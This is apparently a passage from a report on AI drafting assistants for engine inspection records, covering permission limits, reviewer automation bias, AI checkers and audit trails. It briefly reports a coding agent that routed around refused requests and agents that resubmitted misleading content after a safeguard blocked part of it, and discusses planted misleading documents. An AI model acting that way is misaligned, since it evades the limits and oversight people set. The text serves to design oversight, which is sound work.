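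An AI reviewer can read every request without fatigue, and it adds some protection if it can only make the limits stricter, by blocking an action or alerting a person. Its mistakes then mostly cause delays. ChatGPT's safety checks worked this way when Michael and Roesner asked it to send an email that imitated a prompt injection, and it refused. If a reviewer can also grant permission, the limit again depends on a model's judgement.

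Some permission systems learn from a user's earlier decisions and stop asking about actions that the user usually approves. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than preference. If a mechanic approved 39 drafts without reading them, such a system would not ask for approval of the fortieth.

The company also has to decide what should happen after a request is refused. One interviewee had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task in some other way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits. Agents normally try another approach when one is blocked, which is often what the user wants. For an engine record, it is safer to end the job and notify a person. The mechanic can then find out whether the assistant misunderstood the task or the rule was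 wrong.

### How well software experience transfers

Most of this evidence comes from software work. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, while agents in general business systems account for 17. The lessons about access transfer well to maintenance records, because these are usually kept in databases too, and a database handles permissions the same way whether it stores car bookings or blade measurements.

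The frequencies in these studies are much less useful. Many coding agents can run almost any command on a computer, whereas a drafting assistant might need only four or five functions, so it should have far fewer ways to destroy data. None of the studies counted how often an assistant in a hangar or a drug factory tries to exceed its limits.

Approval fatigue probably affects mechanics too, though perhaps less, because a mechanic signs with a personal licence at stake and so has more reason to read carefully than someone approving a change to a test program. Software developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, which may explain why only 23.4% of the practitioners said they would never let an agent delete anything. A company that copied their habits would be too permissive with engine records.

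Damage to a record is also harder to notice. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that showed whether users were aware of the harm, 83% involved users who noticed it immediately. A deleted file can soon stop a program from working, but an engine runs the same when its record names blade 32 instead of blade 23, so the error may remain until the next inspection.

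## Human review: how well it works and how to improve it

Software can't stop every draft that names the wrong blade, so the accuracy of the record depends on how often people notice such mistakes.

### What counts as review

A review must be able to change the outcome, so the reviewer needs the competence, evidence, time and authority to reject the draft. Any of these can be missing even when the paperwork looks complete.

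Purolea's owner had the authority to reject her firm's procedures but not the competence to see what was missing from them. A mechanic who sees only the text of a draft can tell that "blade 132" is wrong in a row of 40 blades, but only the image or a note from the inspection can show that "blade 32" should be "blade 23". A mechanic who has ten seconds per report doesn't have time to open the image.

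A reviewer's lack of authority is harder to see from outside. A mechanic who has the right to reject a draft still has a strong reason not to if rejecting it means retyping it after the shift or explaining to a manager why the aircraft is late. Software can make this worse by requiring one click to accept a draft and a six-field form to reject it.

A signature looks the same in the record whether or not the reviewer checked the report carefully. To tell the difference, a company has to know the reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors that the reviewer removes. The errors left in the record after review are called the residual error.

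### How often drafts are wrong

Drafts contain few invented statements when the software only rearranges existing text. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model sorted finished radiology reports into templates, and junior doctors checked the results. They found content that the original didn't support in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). Omissions were more common. Among the 50 lowest-scoring reports of each type, the main error was an omission in 31 X-ray and 32 CT reports.

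Drafts that a model writes directly from images are much less consistent. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist quoted by the Radiological Society of North America, found that, depending on the model, 28% to 67% of chest X-ray reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained invented findings. The better models' reports can come close to those written by radiologists. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, describes a large study in which reviewers judged that AI reports had missed something in 18.5% of ratings, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' reports.

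Assistants that gather facts from several documents and write to a record are the most similar to the borescope assistant. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents in a simulated hospital system in October 2026. The agents recorded whether someone had passed on an urgent finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up appointments. With only access permissions in place, the agents put at least one seriously wrong or unsupported statement into the record in 19.4% of attempts. The best agent did this in 7.3% of attempts and the worst in 27.1%.

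In about half the cases, the researchers had added a plausible but misleading statement to one document, such as a letter from another hospital that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The serious error rate was 25.0% in these cases and 14.9% in the others. The researchers wrote the cases to be difficult, so these figures don't estimate error rates in a working hospital. But the misleading letter is very similar to an old note that names the wrong blade.

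### How often reviewers notice

In the most direct test of people editing AI drafts, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to answer 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. In a survey, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

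These doctors showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine missed. Missing what the machine missed matters most for inspection, because an image model's worst error is to leave a defect unmarked. Taib and colleagues tested this with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that radiologists detected 71% of the missed cancers when they read alone but only 39% when they read with the AI. Eye tracking also showed that they looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases, as if they took the absence of a mark to mean there was less to find.

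False alarms did less harm in the same experiment. The radiologists judged the images with the AI's 14 false alarms more accurately than they had without the AI. Inexperienced readers may find false alarms harder to dismiss. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment with nine readers. False AI findings made the least experienced much more likely to suspect a bulging blood vessel, while the most experienced rated just as many of those scans normal as before.

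The problem is older than language models. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed readers 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced readers both chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers did so 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%.

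Reviewers can also make a correct output worse. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), an AI model working alone outperformed the people it was assisting, though all of these people were trainees or students.

### Faster reports with no visible loss of accuracy

Results from ordinary working conditions look much better. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists in a 12-hospital system wrote from AI drafts. Average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists rated 400 of these reports and 400 earlier ones without knowing which was which, and found no difference in accuracy. The radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 AI-assisted reports and 16 of 11,980 earlier ones.

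The radiologists were clearly editing the drafts, since their changes to a typical report amounted to 31% of the draft's words for the chest and 63% for other body parts. The drafts needed this attention. In a separate check for collapsed lungs that needed urgent action, the model missed 9 of 33, although radiologists had described eight of those nine as small or uncertain.

Huang's and Biro's results can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Biro measured what happened when a draft was wrong, and Huang measured the average over all reports, most of which probably had usable drafts. Suppose that 3% of Huang's drafts were seriously wrong and the radiologists missed 40% of those. About 5 of the 400 rated AI-assisted reports would then contain a leftover error. The raters agreed unanimously on accuracy in only 61% of cases, so they could hardly have detected such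 a small difference. Counting corrections is no better, because radiologists correct only the errors they notice. The AI drafts may also have prevented some mistakes the radiologists would have made alone, and an unchanged average would not show that either.

In other studies, savings varied with the task and the user. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote 50 reports with and without AI suggestions. Writing time fell by 7.8% overall, which could have been chance, and by 18% for complex reports. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, reports by junior radiologists who started from AI drafts scored 4.36 on average, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist then revised every report before release, so these patients did not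 depend on a junior radiologist's review alone.

Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes an experiment in which five radiologists reviewed AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays. Over the experiment, their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have learned which drafts they could trust, or they may have started checking less. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the researchers want further studies of how growing confidence affects radiologists' decisions.

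### Shearon Harris and Palisades

People reading alone also miss a great deal, so it is unfair to expect an assistant to make no errors. Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, studied this for the NRC after analysts at two American plants missed flaws that were visible in the recorded data. Both cases involved reactor heads, which Ringhals now screens with AI.

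At Shearon Harris, a review in May 2013 found a 0.26-inch signal that analysts had missed in 2012. The root cause analysis concluded that the signal was hard to detect and that the plant's owner could have done little to prevent the miss. But NRC inspectors named cramped quarters, noise, distraction and fatigue from long hours as possible contributors, and noted that nobody had reviewed the data independently.

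The failure at Palisades lasted much longer. In November 2018, the plant found a leak from a crack in one of the tubes that pass through the head. The crack had grown for 12 years. Analysts had seen its signal but attributed it to the shape of the metal, because they believed cracks couldn't form on the inner surface. Their training had focused on the outer surface. They also compared each inspection only with the one before, which hid how much the signal had grown overall. Palisades had no independent review either.

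An AI assistant could easily have made the problem at Palisades worse. If it had started each draft from the last report, it would have given every new analyst the same harmless explanation in fluent prose, with no way to detect that the first analyst had been wrong.

Sanquist and Harrison found no human factors research on analysing this kind of recorded data, so they turned to medicine. In work from 1959, experienced radiologists missed 30% of the abnormal findings on chest X-rays, and radiologists who read the same X-ray twice disagreed with themselves 20% of the time. More recent work puts errors at 3.5% to 4% of all imaging studies. This figure is lower partly because it counts every study, including the many with no abnormalities. Even now, five radiologists reading chest X-rays without AI detected between 54.2% and 80.7% of abnormalities, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative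 AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time*.

### What medical results can say about inspection

Radiology is a reasonable stand-in for inspection because both jobs involve searching images for rare abnormalities, comparing them with earlier images and writing a report that others will act on. But results don't automatically transfer, even within medicine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, warns that no comparable experiment had yet exposed them to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during scanning. Its advice on automation bias relies on evidence from mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue samples, and borescope inspection differs from these even more than ultrasound does.

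The experiments probably make reviewers look better in some ways and worse in others than they would be in a hangar. Biro's doctors were given errors in 4 of 18 drafts, and Taib's radiologists were given wrong outputs for 28 of 60 mammograms, so they had more reminders to stay alert than a mechanic who meets one serious error in every 33 drafts. But the mechanic can put the probe back to look at the blade again, and can check the nick against a numerical limit in the manual. The mechanic also risks losing a licence, unlike participants in a simulation.

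The medical studies are good evidence that qualified people often accept wrong drafts, but they don't reliably predict how often a particular group of mechanics will. Until a company has measured its own reviewers, it might reasonably plan for them to catch between one-third and two-thirds of wrong drafts.

### What one reviewer leaves behind, and what a second adds

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 drafts and 30 of them contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 60% of the faulty drafts stops 18 and lets 12 into the record.

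| Who reviews the 1,000 drafts | Serious errors left |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 |
| One reviewer who catches a third, as Biro's doctors did | 20 |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 12 |
| The same, plus a second who catches 60% of what is left | about 5 |
| The same, plus a second who catches 20% of what is left | about 10 |

A more accurate assistant doesn't necessarily leave fewer errors in the record. If an assistant makes 30 errors and the mechanic catches 60% of them, 12 remain. If a new version makes only 15, but the mechanic trusts it more and catches only 20% of them, 12 still remain.

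The last two rows of the table differ in whether the reviewers miss different errors or the same ones. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors will together miss 16% (40% of 40%) only if every error is equally hard to see or the reviewers find different things hard, though people often assume the 16% figure regardless.

Suppose instead that 15 of the 30 errors are obvious and every reviewer catches them, but each reviewer catches only 20% of the other 15. The first reviewer removes all 15 obvious errors and 3 of the hard ones, which is 60% overall, and leaves 12 hard ones. An equally good second reviewer, working independently, removes 20% of those and leaves about 10. The second reviewer catches a smaller share, despite working just as hard, because the first has already removed all the obvious errors.

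Repeated review is also less effective when reviewers can see each other's conclusions. At Palisades, inspections over 12 years gave analysts several chances to catch the same crack, but each analyst could see the previous conclusion. Analysts at Comanche Peak also missed cracks despite double reading. A second mechanic who opens a draft that a colleague has already signed has the same disadvantage, and can use the signature to justify a quick look.

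An AI draft can make reviewers' judgments more alike even if the reviewers never speak to each other. When Diagnostic Imaging's five radiologists used AI reports, the range of their detection rates narrowed from 54.2–80.7% to 71.1–80.8%. The lowest rate clearly improved, but the highest specificity fell from 93.4% to 87.3%, and all five radiologists' specificities ended up within about two percentage points of each other. Two reviewers are less useful as a check on the AI if both have moved towards its findings.

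Evidence also suggests that second reviewers find different things. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists marked errors in the same reports, and about 80% of the marked errors in the AI-written reports had a mark from only one radiologist. If every mark was a real error and the reviewers worked independently, each caught only about one error in five. More likely, they partly disagreed about what counts as an error. A second opinion would then be valuable for a doubtful finding, but less so for a wrong blade number.

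Sanquist and Harrison recommend double reading. At one nuclear inspection company they describe, two analysts review the same data at the same time, and neither sees the other's results until both have finished. For the borescope assistant, the second mechanic should likewise get the images and measurements without the draft or the first mechanic's decision. At two minutes per draft, a second review of all 1,000 would take 33 hours and remove between 2 and 7 more errors. A second review makes more sense for the findings that could do the most damage, such as suspected cracks and nicks close to the limit.

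### Judging the images before seeing the draft

In one study, judging a case before seeing the AI's answer hardly helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, because they changed their minds afterwards. Pesapane and colleagues tested six breast radiologists on 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists who saw the AI's answer first followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%), while those who judged first then abandoned a correct answer in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

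The researchers still suggest that readers do a first reading unaided and write down their opinion. I think the case for this is good despite the numbers, because Taib's radiologists missed cancers after searching less. A mechanic who has already watched every blade without the software's boxes can't have searched less because of them.

The note also shows when the mechanic has changed their mind. The mechanic could watch the blades with the boxes switched off and enter the blade number, type of damage and depth in a short form. The software would then show its findings, and the assistant would write the draft from the form, which would still save typing. If the mechanic later deletes a defect from the form to match the software, the form should keep both versions, the mechanic should give a reason, and a colleague should look at the blade.

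### Linking each sentence to its source

Reviewers can check a draft faster when each sentence links to the note, measurement or image it is based on. If the draft mentions "blade 32" but the linked image is labelled 23, the mechanic can see the mistake immediately.

The closest thing to a test of this is the last part of Pesapane's experiment, in which heatmaps showed the areas of the mammogram that had influenced the AI. Readers followed wrong recommendations about half as often with the heatmaps as without them, in 17.8% of cases when they saw the AI's recommendation first and 17.2% when they judged first. But the heatmap session came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. There were only six readers, and half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

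Links work less well when the source is wrong. Eminovic's agents cited the altered document for 58% of the serious errors they wrote into records in the misleading cases. A reviewer who followed the link would find a letter that matched the draft. The software should therefore also show any source that contradicts the draft, as Eminovic and colleagues recommend.

Linking the draft's sentences to their sources doesn't show what the draft left out. Omissions were the main fault in the weakest restructured reports, so the review screen should also highlight the parts of the mechanic's notes that the draft didn't use. An omitted remark such as "I couldn't get the probe square to it" would then stand out.

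### Planting test errors

A company can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in some drafts, as Biro did. It can't measure this from ordinary work, where the missed errors are unknown. If a reviewer catches 18 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank two good reviewers.

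Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. The experiments described here used planted errors to measure reviewers' performance and didn't test whether regular planting improves it, so a company should not count on this benefit.

A planted error could reach the engine's record, so the company should keep the test drafts in the staging area, and the transfer program should reject them even with a valid signature. The reviewer should learn the result immediately after signing. Mechanics should know that tests happen, and managers should use the results to fix the process before they blame anyone, or people will learn to look for the tests.

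### Limiting the workload

NRC inspectors said that long hours and distractions may have contributed to the incident at Shearon Harris, which is a reason to limit both. Sanquist and Harrison recommend regular breaks, a quiet room with a door, and finishing each set of data without interruption. One of the seven specialists they interviewed started again from the beginning whenever someone interrupted him. These precautions are sensible, but the evidence comes from interviews, two incidents and medical research, and none of it shows how many drafts a reviewer can safely check per shift.

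Drafting software makes it easy to produce more reports than people can check. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* says that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review over 100 reports a day on average. If a mechanic needs three minutes to compare a draft with its images, 100 drafts take five hours. A company should base the number of drafts on how long a proper check takes, and let unchecked drafts wait. Approval fatigue is another reason not to ask the mechanic for trivial confirmations.

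Reducing the workload can conflict with finding more defects. *Automation bias in action* (Taib et al., 2026) concludes that developers should set the AI's threshold with missed cancers in mind, which usually means more flags. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that mammograms with four or more flags took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none. A company that lowers the threshold has to allow for the extra time.

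### A second AI as checker

Language models are quite good at finding errors in text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 reports in which researchers had planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. GPT-4, now an old model, found 82.7% of the errors, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists and 80.0% for less experienced doctors. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, a newer model found between 83% and 94% of errors, depending on the set of reports.

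Checking an agent's work before it reaches the record has proved harder. Eminovic and colleagues first added 11 fixed checks, such as whether a cited document existed and was current. The share of attempts with a serious error fell from 19.4% to 16.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding an AI checker reduced the share to 13.2%, about a third lower than at the start.

The checker also stopped a lot of good work. With both layers in place, only 191 of 595 blocked actions (32%) would have caused an error. In 24% of the attempts with at least one correct block, a serious error still remained in the record, sometimes because the agent removed only the part that the safeguard had flagged and resubmitted the misleading content. This supports ending the borescope assistant's job after a blocked action and calling a person.

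Using a larger model as the checker did not reduce errors further in the two agents where the researchers tried it. They think the remaining errors came from misleading information that looked well supported, which a more capable checker may also fail to catch. The six agents, from five developers besides the one that made the checker, showed a similar pattern.

With permissions alone, no agent made a serious error in 21 of the 48 basic scenarios, while all six made serious errors in three. If their errors had been independent, it would have been unlikely for all six to fail in even one scenario.

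An AI checker can fail to reduce the number of errors in the record if it misses the same errors as the human reviewer. Of the 30 errors in the earlier example, 15 are obvious and 15 are hard to spot. If the AI checker removes 10 of the obvious ones, the mechanic receives 20 errors and catches the 5 remaining obvious ones and 3 of the hard ones. Twelve errors still reach the record, the same number as without the checker. The company would see that the checker found a third of all errors, even though the engine records were no more accurate.

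A checker is more useful if it has evidence that the first model didn't use. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* also describes a test of software that looks for confusions of left and right. The software's accuracy rose from 97.4% to 98.3% when it could examine the image as well as the text. The gain was small, but a checker that has only the text cannot detect a report that is internally consistent but wrong. For the blade, the equivalent check would compare the draft with the stored image and its label.

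The mechanic should see the checker's warnings only after finishing an independent review. If the screen shows "no problems found" at the start, the mechanic may search less carefully, as the radiologists in Taib's study did when the AI marked nothing.

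## Logs: showing who wrote, changed and approved each entry

Suppose a draft with the wrong blade number gets past every check, and the damaged blade later fails. Investigators can't tell from the signed entry where the mistake came from, because "blade 32" looks the same whether the assistant generated it, the mechanic typed it or someone changed it a month later. They need an audit trail, a time-stamped history of who or what created, changed, reviewed or approved the entry. It should show what information the assistant was given, what it proposed, what the mechanic changed, and whether anyone altered the entry after approval.

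### What to record

| Field | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Images, notes and documents the assistant received | An old note about another blade could explain the error |
| Versions of the models and of the software around them | If one version is faulty, the company can find every other draft it produced |
| Instructions to the language model | A small change in wording can affect all later drafts |
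| The assistant's full output | Running the model again may give different text |
| Refused requests | They may reveal a misleading document or a badly written rule |
| Reviewer's identity and role | Someone has to be able to explain the decision |
| Edits, with old value, new value and reason | They separate the assistant's mistakes from the mechanic's |
| Times, with the time zone | They show the order of events and which evidence was available |
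| The exact text the mechanic approved | Any later change will show up as a difference |

A log can sometimes record a model's version number instead of its output. If an image model is frozen, like the one at Ringhals, an investigator who has the images and the right version can run it again. This is less reliable with a language model, because it often words the same draft differently each time and its vendor may have withdrawn it before the investigation.

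A log can easily omit a person's informal notes. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes software that drafts police reports from body camera audio. Officers can type or dictate extra details beforehand. The audit trail shows that they did so, but the system doesn't store what they typed or said. If the draft mentions a knife that nobody on the recording mentions, an investigator can't tell whether the officer added that detail or the software invented it. The borescope assistant's log should therefore keep the mechanic's rough notes, even the badly spelled ones.

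### A log for the nick report

In this invented log, the assistant writes 32 instead of 23 and the mechanic, J. Marsh, misses the error. The company hasn't yet programmed its rule check to compare the draft with the mechanic's form. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Who or what | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:41:20 | J. Marsh, mechanic | Saves form: blade 23, leading edge, nick 0.4 mm deep, "probe not square" |
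| 09:42:05 | Image model 4.2 | Marks a nick in image 871 |
| 09:43:10 | Assistant, language model 2.1, instructions 14 | Reads the form, the result for image 871, the engine's history and the manual |
| 09:43:18 | Assistant | Saves draft 1: "Nick on blade 32, leading edge, 0.4 mm deep" |
| 09:43:21 | Rule check | Refuses the assistant's request to close the inspection task, ends the job and alerts Marsh |
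| 09:47:02 | J. Marsh | Opens draft 1 |
| 09:47:40 | J. Marsh | Adds "Probe was not square to the nick" and "Within limits, reinspect within 50 flights" |
| 09:47:55 | J. Marsh | Signs draft 2 as approver, without having opened image 871 beside it |
| 09:47:56 | Transfer program | Checks the signature and adds draft 2 to the record as entry 5530 |
| 10 March, 14:20:11 | R. Costa, inspector | Reports that blade 32 is undamaged and that blade 23 has a nick |
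| 14:36:48 | J. Marsh | Signs a correction to entry 5530: blade 32 becomes 23. Reason: "Draft had wrong number, my form says 23" |

Marsh had the right number before the assistant wrote anything, so the assistant introduced the error. Marsh restored a missing remark about the probe, but signed 53 seconds after opening the draft and never compared it with the image.

The log doesn't show why the model wrote 32. If the engine's history mentions an old repair to blade 32, the number may have come from there, but the investigator could only guess. The refused request is easier to follow up, because the investigator can search the same history for a note telling the reader to close the task.

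Entry 5530 named the wrong blade for a week. The original text stays readable after the correction, so nobody can later claim that the entry was always right. To warn the people who relied on it, the company would also need to know who opened the entry that week and which programs read it. Many systems record only logins, which wouldn't show either.

### Legal duties

The FDA's Part 11 has required audit trails for electronic drug manufacturing records since 1997. Under § 11.10(e), in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, the computer must generate the trail itself and record when operators create, modify or delete a record. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and make it available to the FDA. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, Buta considers this one of the most poorly implemented requirements for such systems, because many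 teams assume that a user name and a time stamp are enough.

The EU's proposed rules are more detailed. PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the 2025 draft revision of the guidance on computerised systems in drug manufacturing, calls for:

- the user's identity, and the role if the user has more than one
- the old and the new value of anything changed
- the date and time of the event, logged as it happens
- the reason for the change, which the system should ask for automatically.

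No user should be able to edit the audit trail. Only an administrator who has no part in manufacturing may switch it off or change its settings, and doing so must create an entry. Someone not directly involved in the work should review the trail, normally before the company releases the batch. PIC/S accepts that reading every entry may not be effective and wants reviewers to focus on the riskiest changes and the reasons given for them.

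Under the current Annex 11, each change or deletion should already have a documented reason. According to *Audit Trail Review by the QP / Dealing with a Lack of Justification*, inspectors may treat a missing reason as a deficiency if the system can record one. *Setpoint Changes and Audit Trail Review* says that audit trails should "in future" track the creation of data as well as changes and deletions. Tracking creation matters for AI assistants because their main contribution is new text.

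Neither Part 11 nor the draft Annex 11 clearly covers entries made by an AI assistant. Part 11 refers to "operator entries and actions", and the draft Annex 11 calls for logging "all manual user interactions". An assistant that saves a draft through its service account isn't obviously an operator, and its action isn't manual. Read literally, the rules would let a company log Marsh's signature and leave out the draft that the assistant had saved four minutes earlier. That would be hard to reconcile with the draft annex's glossary, which defines an audit trail as a record that allows someone to reconstruct how an entry came about. A company should log the assistant's actions as fully as the mechanic's, even if the rules don't clearly require it.

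The EU AI Act deals more directly with logging by the AI system itself, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

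Six months is a short minimum for keeping logs about an engine. If the nick on blade 23 starts a crack that breaks the blade in its third year, a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period will still have the signed entry but no way to find out who wrote "32". Part 11 is a much better model for aviation because it requires the audit trail to be kept as long as the record.

Neither Part 11 nor the AI Act sets out a log format. Technical standards do that, and the main international one is ISO/IEC 24970, on event logging in AI systems. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), it had reached its final draft by June 2026, while its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage. The German standards body's entry for its adoption of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), already uses the name "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still labels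 the European version a final draft. A company buying an assistant now should therefore be wary of a vendor that claims long-standing compliance.

According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft covers changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, and changes around it, such as different users or a different environment. For the borescope assistant, a new camera or an unfamiliar engine type would belong in the log along with the model version.

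### Whether to keep the AI's original draft

The sample log keeps the assistant's first draft as well as the text that Marsh signed. Without the first draft, investigators would see only that Marsh had approved the wrong blade number, and would probably assume Marsh had typed it.

In 2025, EFF, an American digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One, software that drafts police reports, and found that it didn't save its original drafts. The officer edited the draft, signed a statement that it was accurate, and copied the text into the police report. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The exported logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the software.

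EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, so its conclusions deserve some caution, but Axon agreed with it on this point. An Axon product manager said the company didn't store the original "by design", because it didn't want "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another representative compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report while typing.

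The comparison isn't very convincing, because an officer who rewrites their own sentence is the author of both versions. As EFF points out, the officer and the AI both contribute to a Draft One report, and a court may need to know which of them first described a gesture as threatening. An investigator may also need to know whether a person or the AI first wrote "within limits" in a draft.

California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted by the California State Senate, supported the law because police narratives often become "the default truth", even when they contain errors. Inspection records are treated in much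 the same way.

Axon appears to have changed the product. Its May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the auditing features, so Axon apparently could have kept the drafts before but chose not to.

A company can also compare old drafts with the signed versions to measure how much its mechanics change. If they changed 30% of the words in January and 5% in June, either the drafts have improved or the mechanics are checking less, and planted errors can help to tell which. Edits alone are a poor measure of care. Marsh's added sentences would count as a substantial edit, but the wrong number stayed in. The measure gets worse if the company makes it a target, as some police agencies do when they set Draft One to reject a report until the officer has changed a minimum amount of text. An officer in a hurry can meet that minimum by rewording a few harmless sentences.

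In medicine, the most serious objection to keeping drafts is privacy, because a draft may include something a patient said that the doctor rightly left out of the notes. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes one way to learn from drafts while keeping less personal data. The company compares AI drafts with finished reports to learn a police agency's preferred style, keeps only the edit patterns that appear in more than 60% of the pairs, and deletes its working copies within six hours. This works for style, but it would miss a rare error, such as a wrong blade number in 3% of drafts. To investigate rare errors, a company has to keep the individual drafts, so restricting who may open them is a better way to protect privacy than deleting them.

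Drafts take little space to store. At about three kilobytes each, 1,000 of them take up three megabytes, less than many single photographs. Borescope video takes far more, but keeping only the flagged images would discard the evidence of any crack the software missed. A company that can't keep all the video indefinitely should at least keep it until the next inspection of the same parts, when someone can compare the old and new video.

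Legal exposure is a bad reason to delete drafts, because the deleted text might have cleared the mechanic. A fairer worry is that a lawyer might present the assistant's words as the mechanic's own first account. California addresses this by specifying that an AI draft is not an officer's statement. A company can label its stored drafts the same way, but only a law or a court can settle how others may use them.

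The concern that logs encourage defensive behaviour is harder to dismiss. Suppose the image model marks a smear of oil as a crack. A mechanic who deletes the mark knows the log will permanently show the disagreement, which will look terrible if the blade ever breaks. Leaving the mark is safer for the mechanic, even if that grounds a sound engine. Other mechanics might make pointless edits to look diligent. The company can reduce this pressure by asking for a short reason when someone rejects a finding and treating a reasoned rejection as good work even if it later proves wrong.

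On balance, safety-critical companies should keep the assistant's first draft and the exact text that the mechanic signed for as long as they keep the official record. They don't need to keep every keystroke in between. They should also mark each AI-assisted entry in a searchable field. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't list the reports written with Draft One, while the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County found over 3,000 by searching for the disclosure its reports contain. An airline that discovers a fault in language model 2.1 will need to run the same kind of search quickly.

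### Keeping the log out of reach

The assistant should have no access to the log, because a log it can edit isn't reliable evidence of what it did. The rule check, the staging area and the transfer program should write the log as events pass through them. The log should also be on a separate system from the data so that one deletion can't destroy both, since a single deletion destroyed both PocketOS's database and its backups.

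People, including administrators with full access, can also alter logs. Tamper-evident storage makes such changes detectable, usually by using a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character will in practice produce a different hash. In a hash chain, each log entry also contains the hash of the previous entry.

Suppose someone changes the assistant's draft in the sample log from 32 to 23 to make the assistant look reliable. The hash of that entry no longer matches the copy in the next one, so a simple program can find the break. An administrator could hide the break by recalculating every later hash. If the company sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, the rewritten chain will not match the auditor's copy. Someone could still change that day's entries undetected before the hash goes out, so a company at greater risk should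 send hashes more often.

Drug regulators already use parts of this approach. Part 11 requires companies to validate that their systems can detect altered records. For electronic records signed on paper, the PIC/S draft suggests printing the record's hash on the signature page, so that a later change to the record invalidates the signature. If anyone tries to change an electronically signed record, the system should either block the change or show the record as unsigned.

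Hashes reveal changes to the log, but the company still needs copies elsewhere to restore lost data. Hashes also don't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If Marsh had signed with a colleague's card, the colleague's name would be in the log and the hash chain would show no sign of a problem.

### Clicking and looking

The log shows that Marsh opened the draft at 09:47:02 and signed it 53 seconds later, but it can't show what Marsh read in between. A log may even lack a signature, because Draft One lets officers copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before requiring one.

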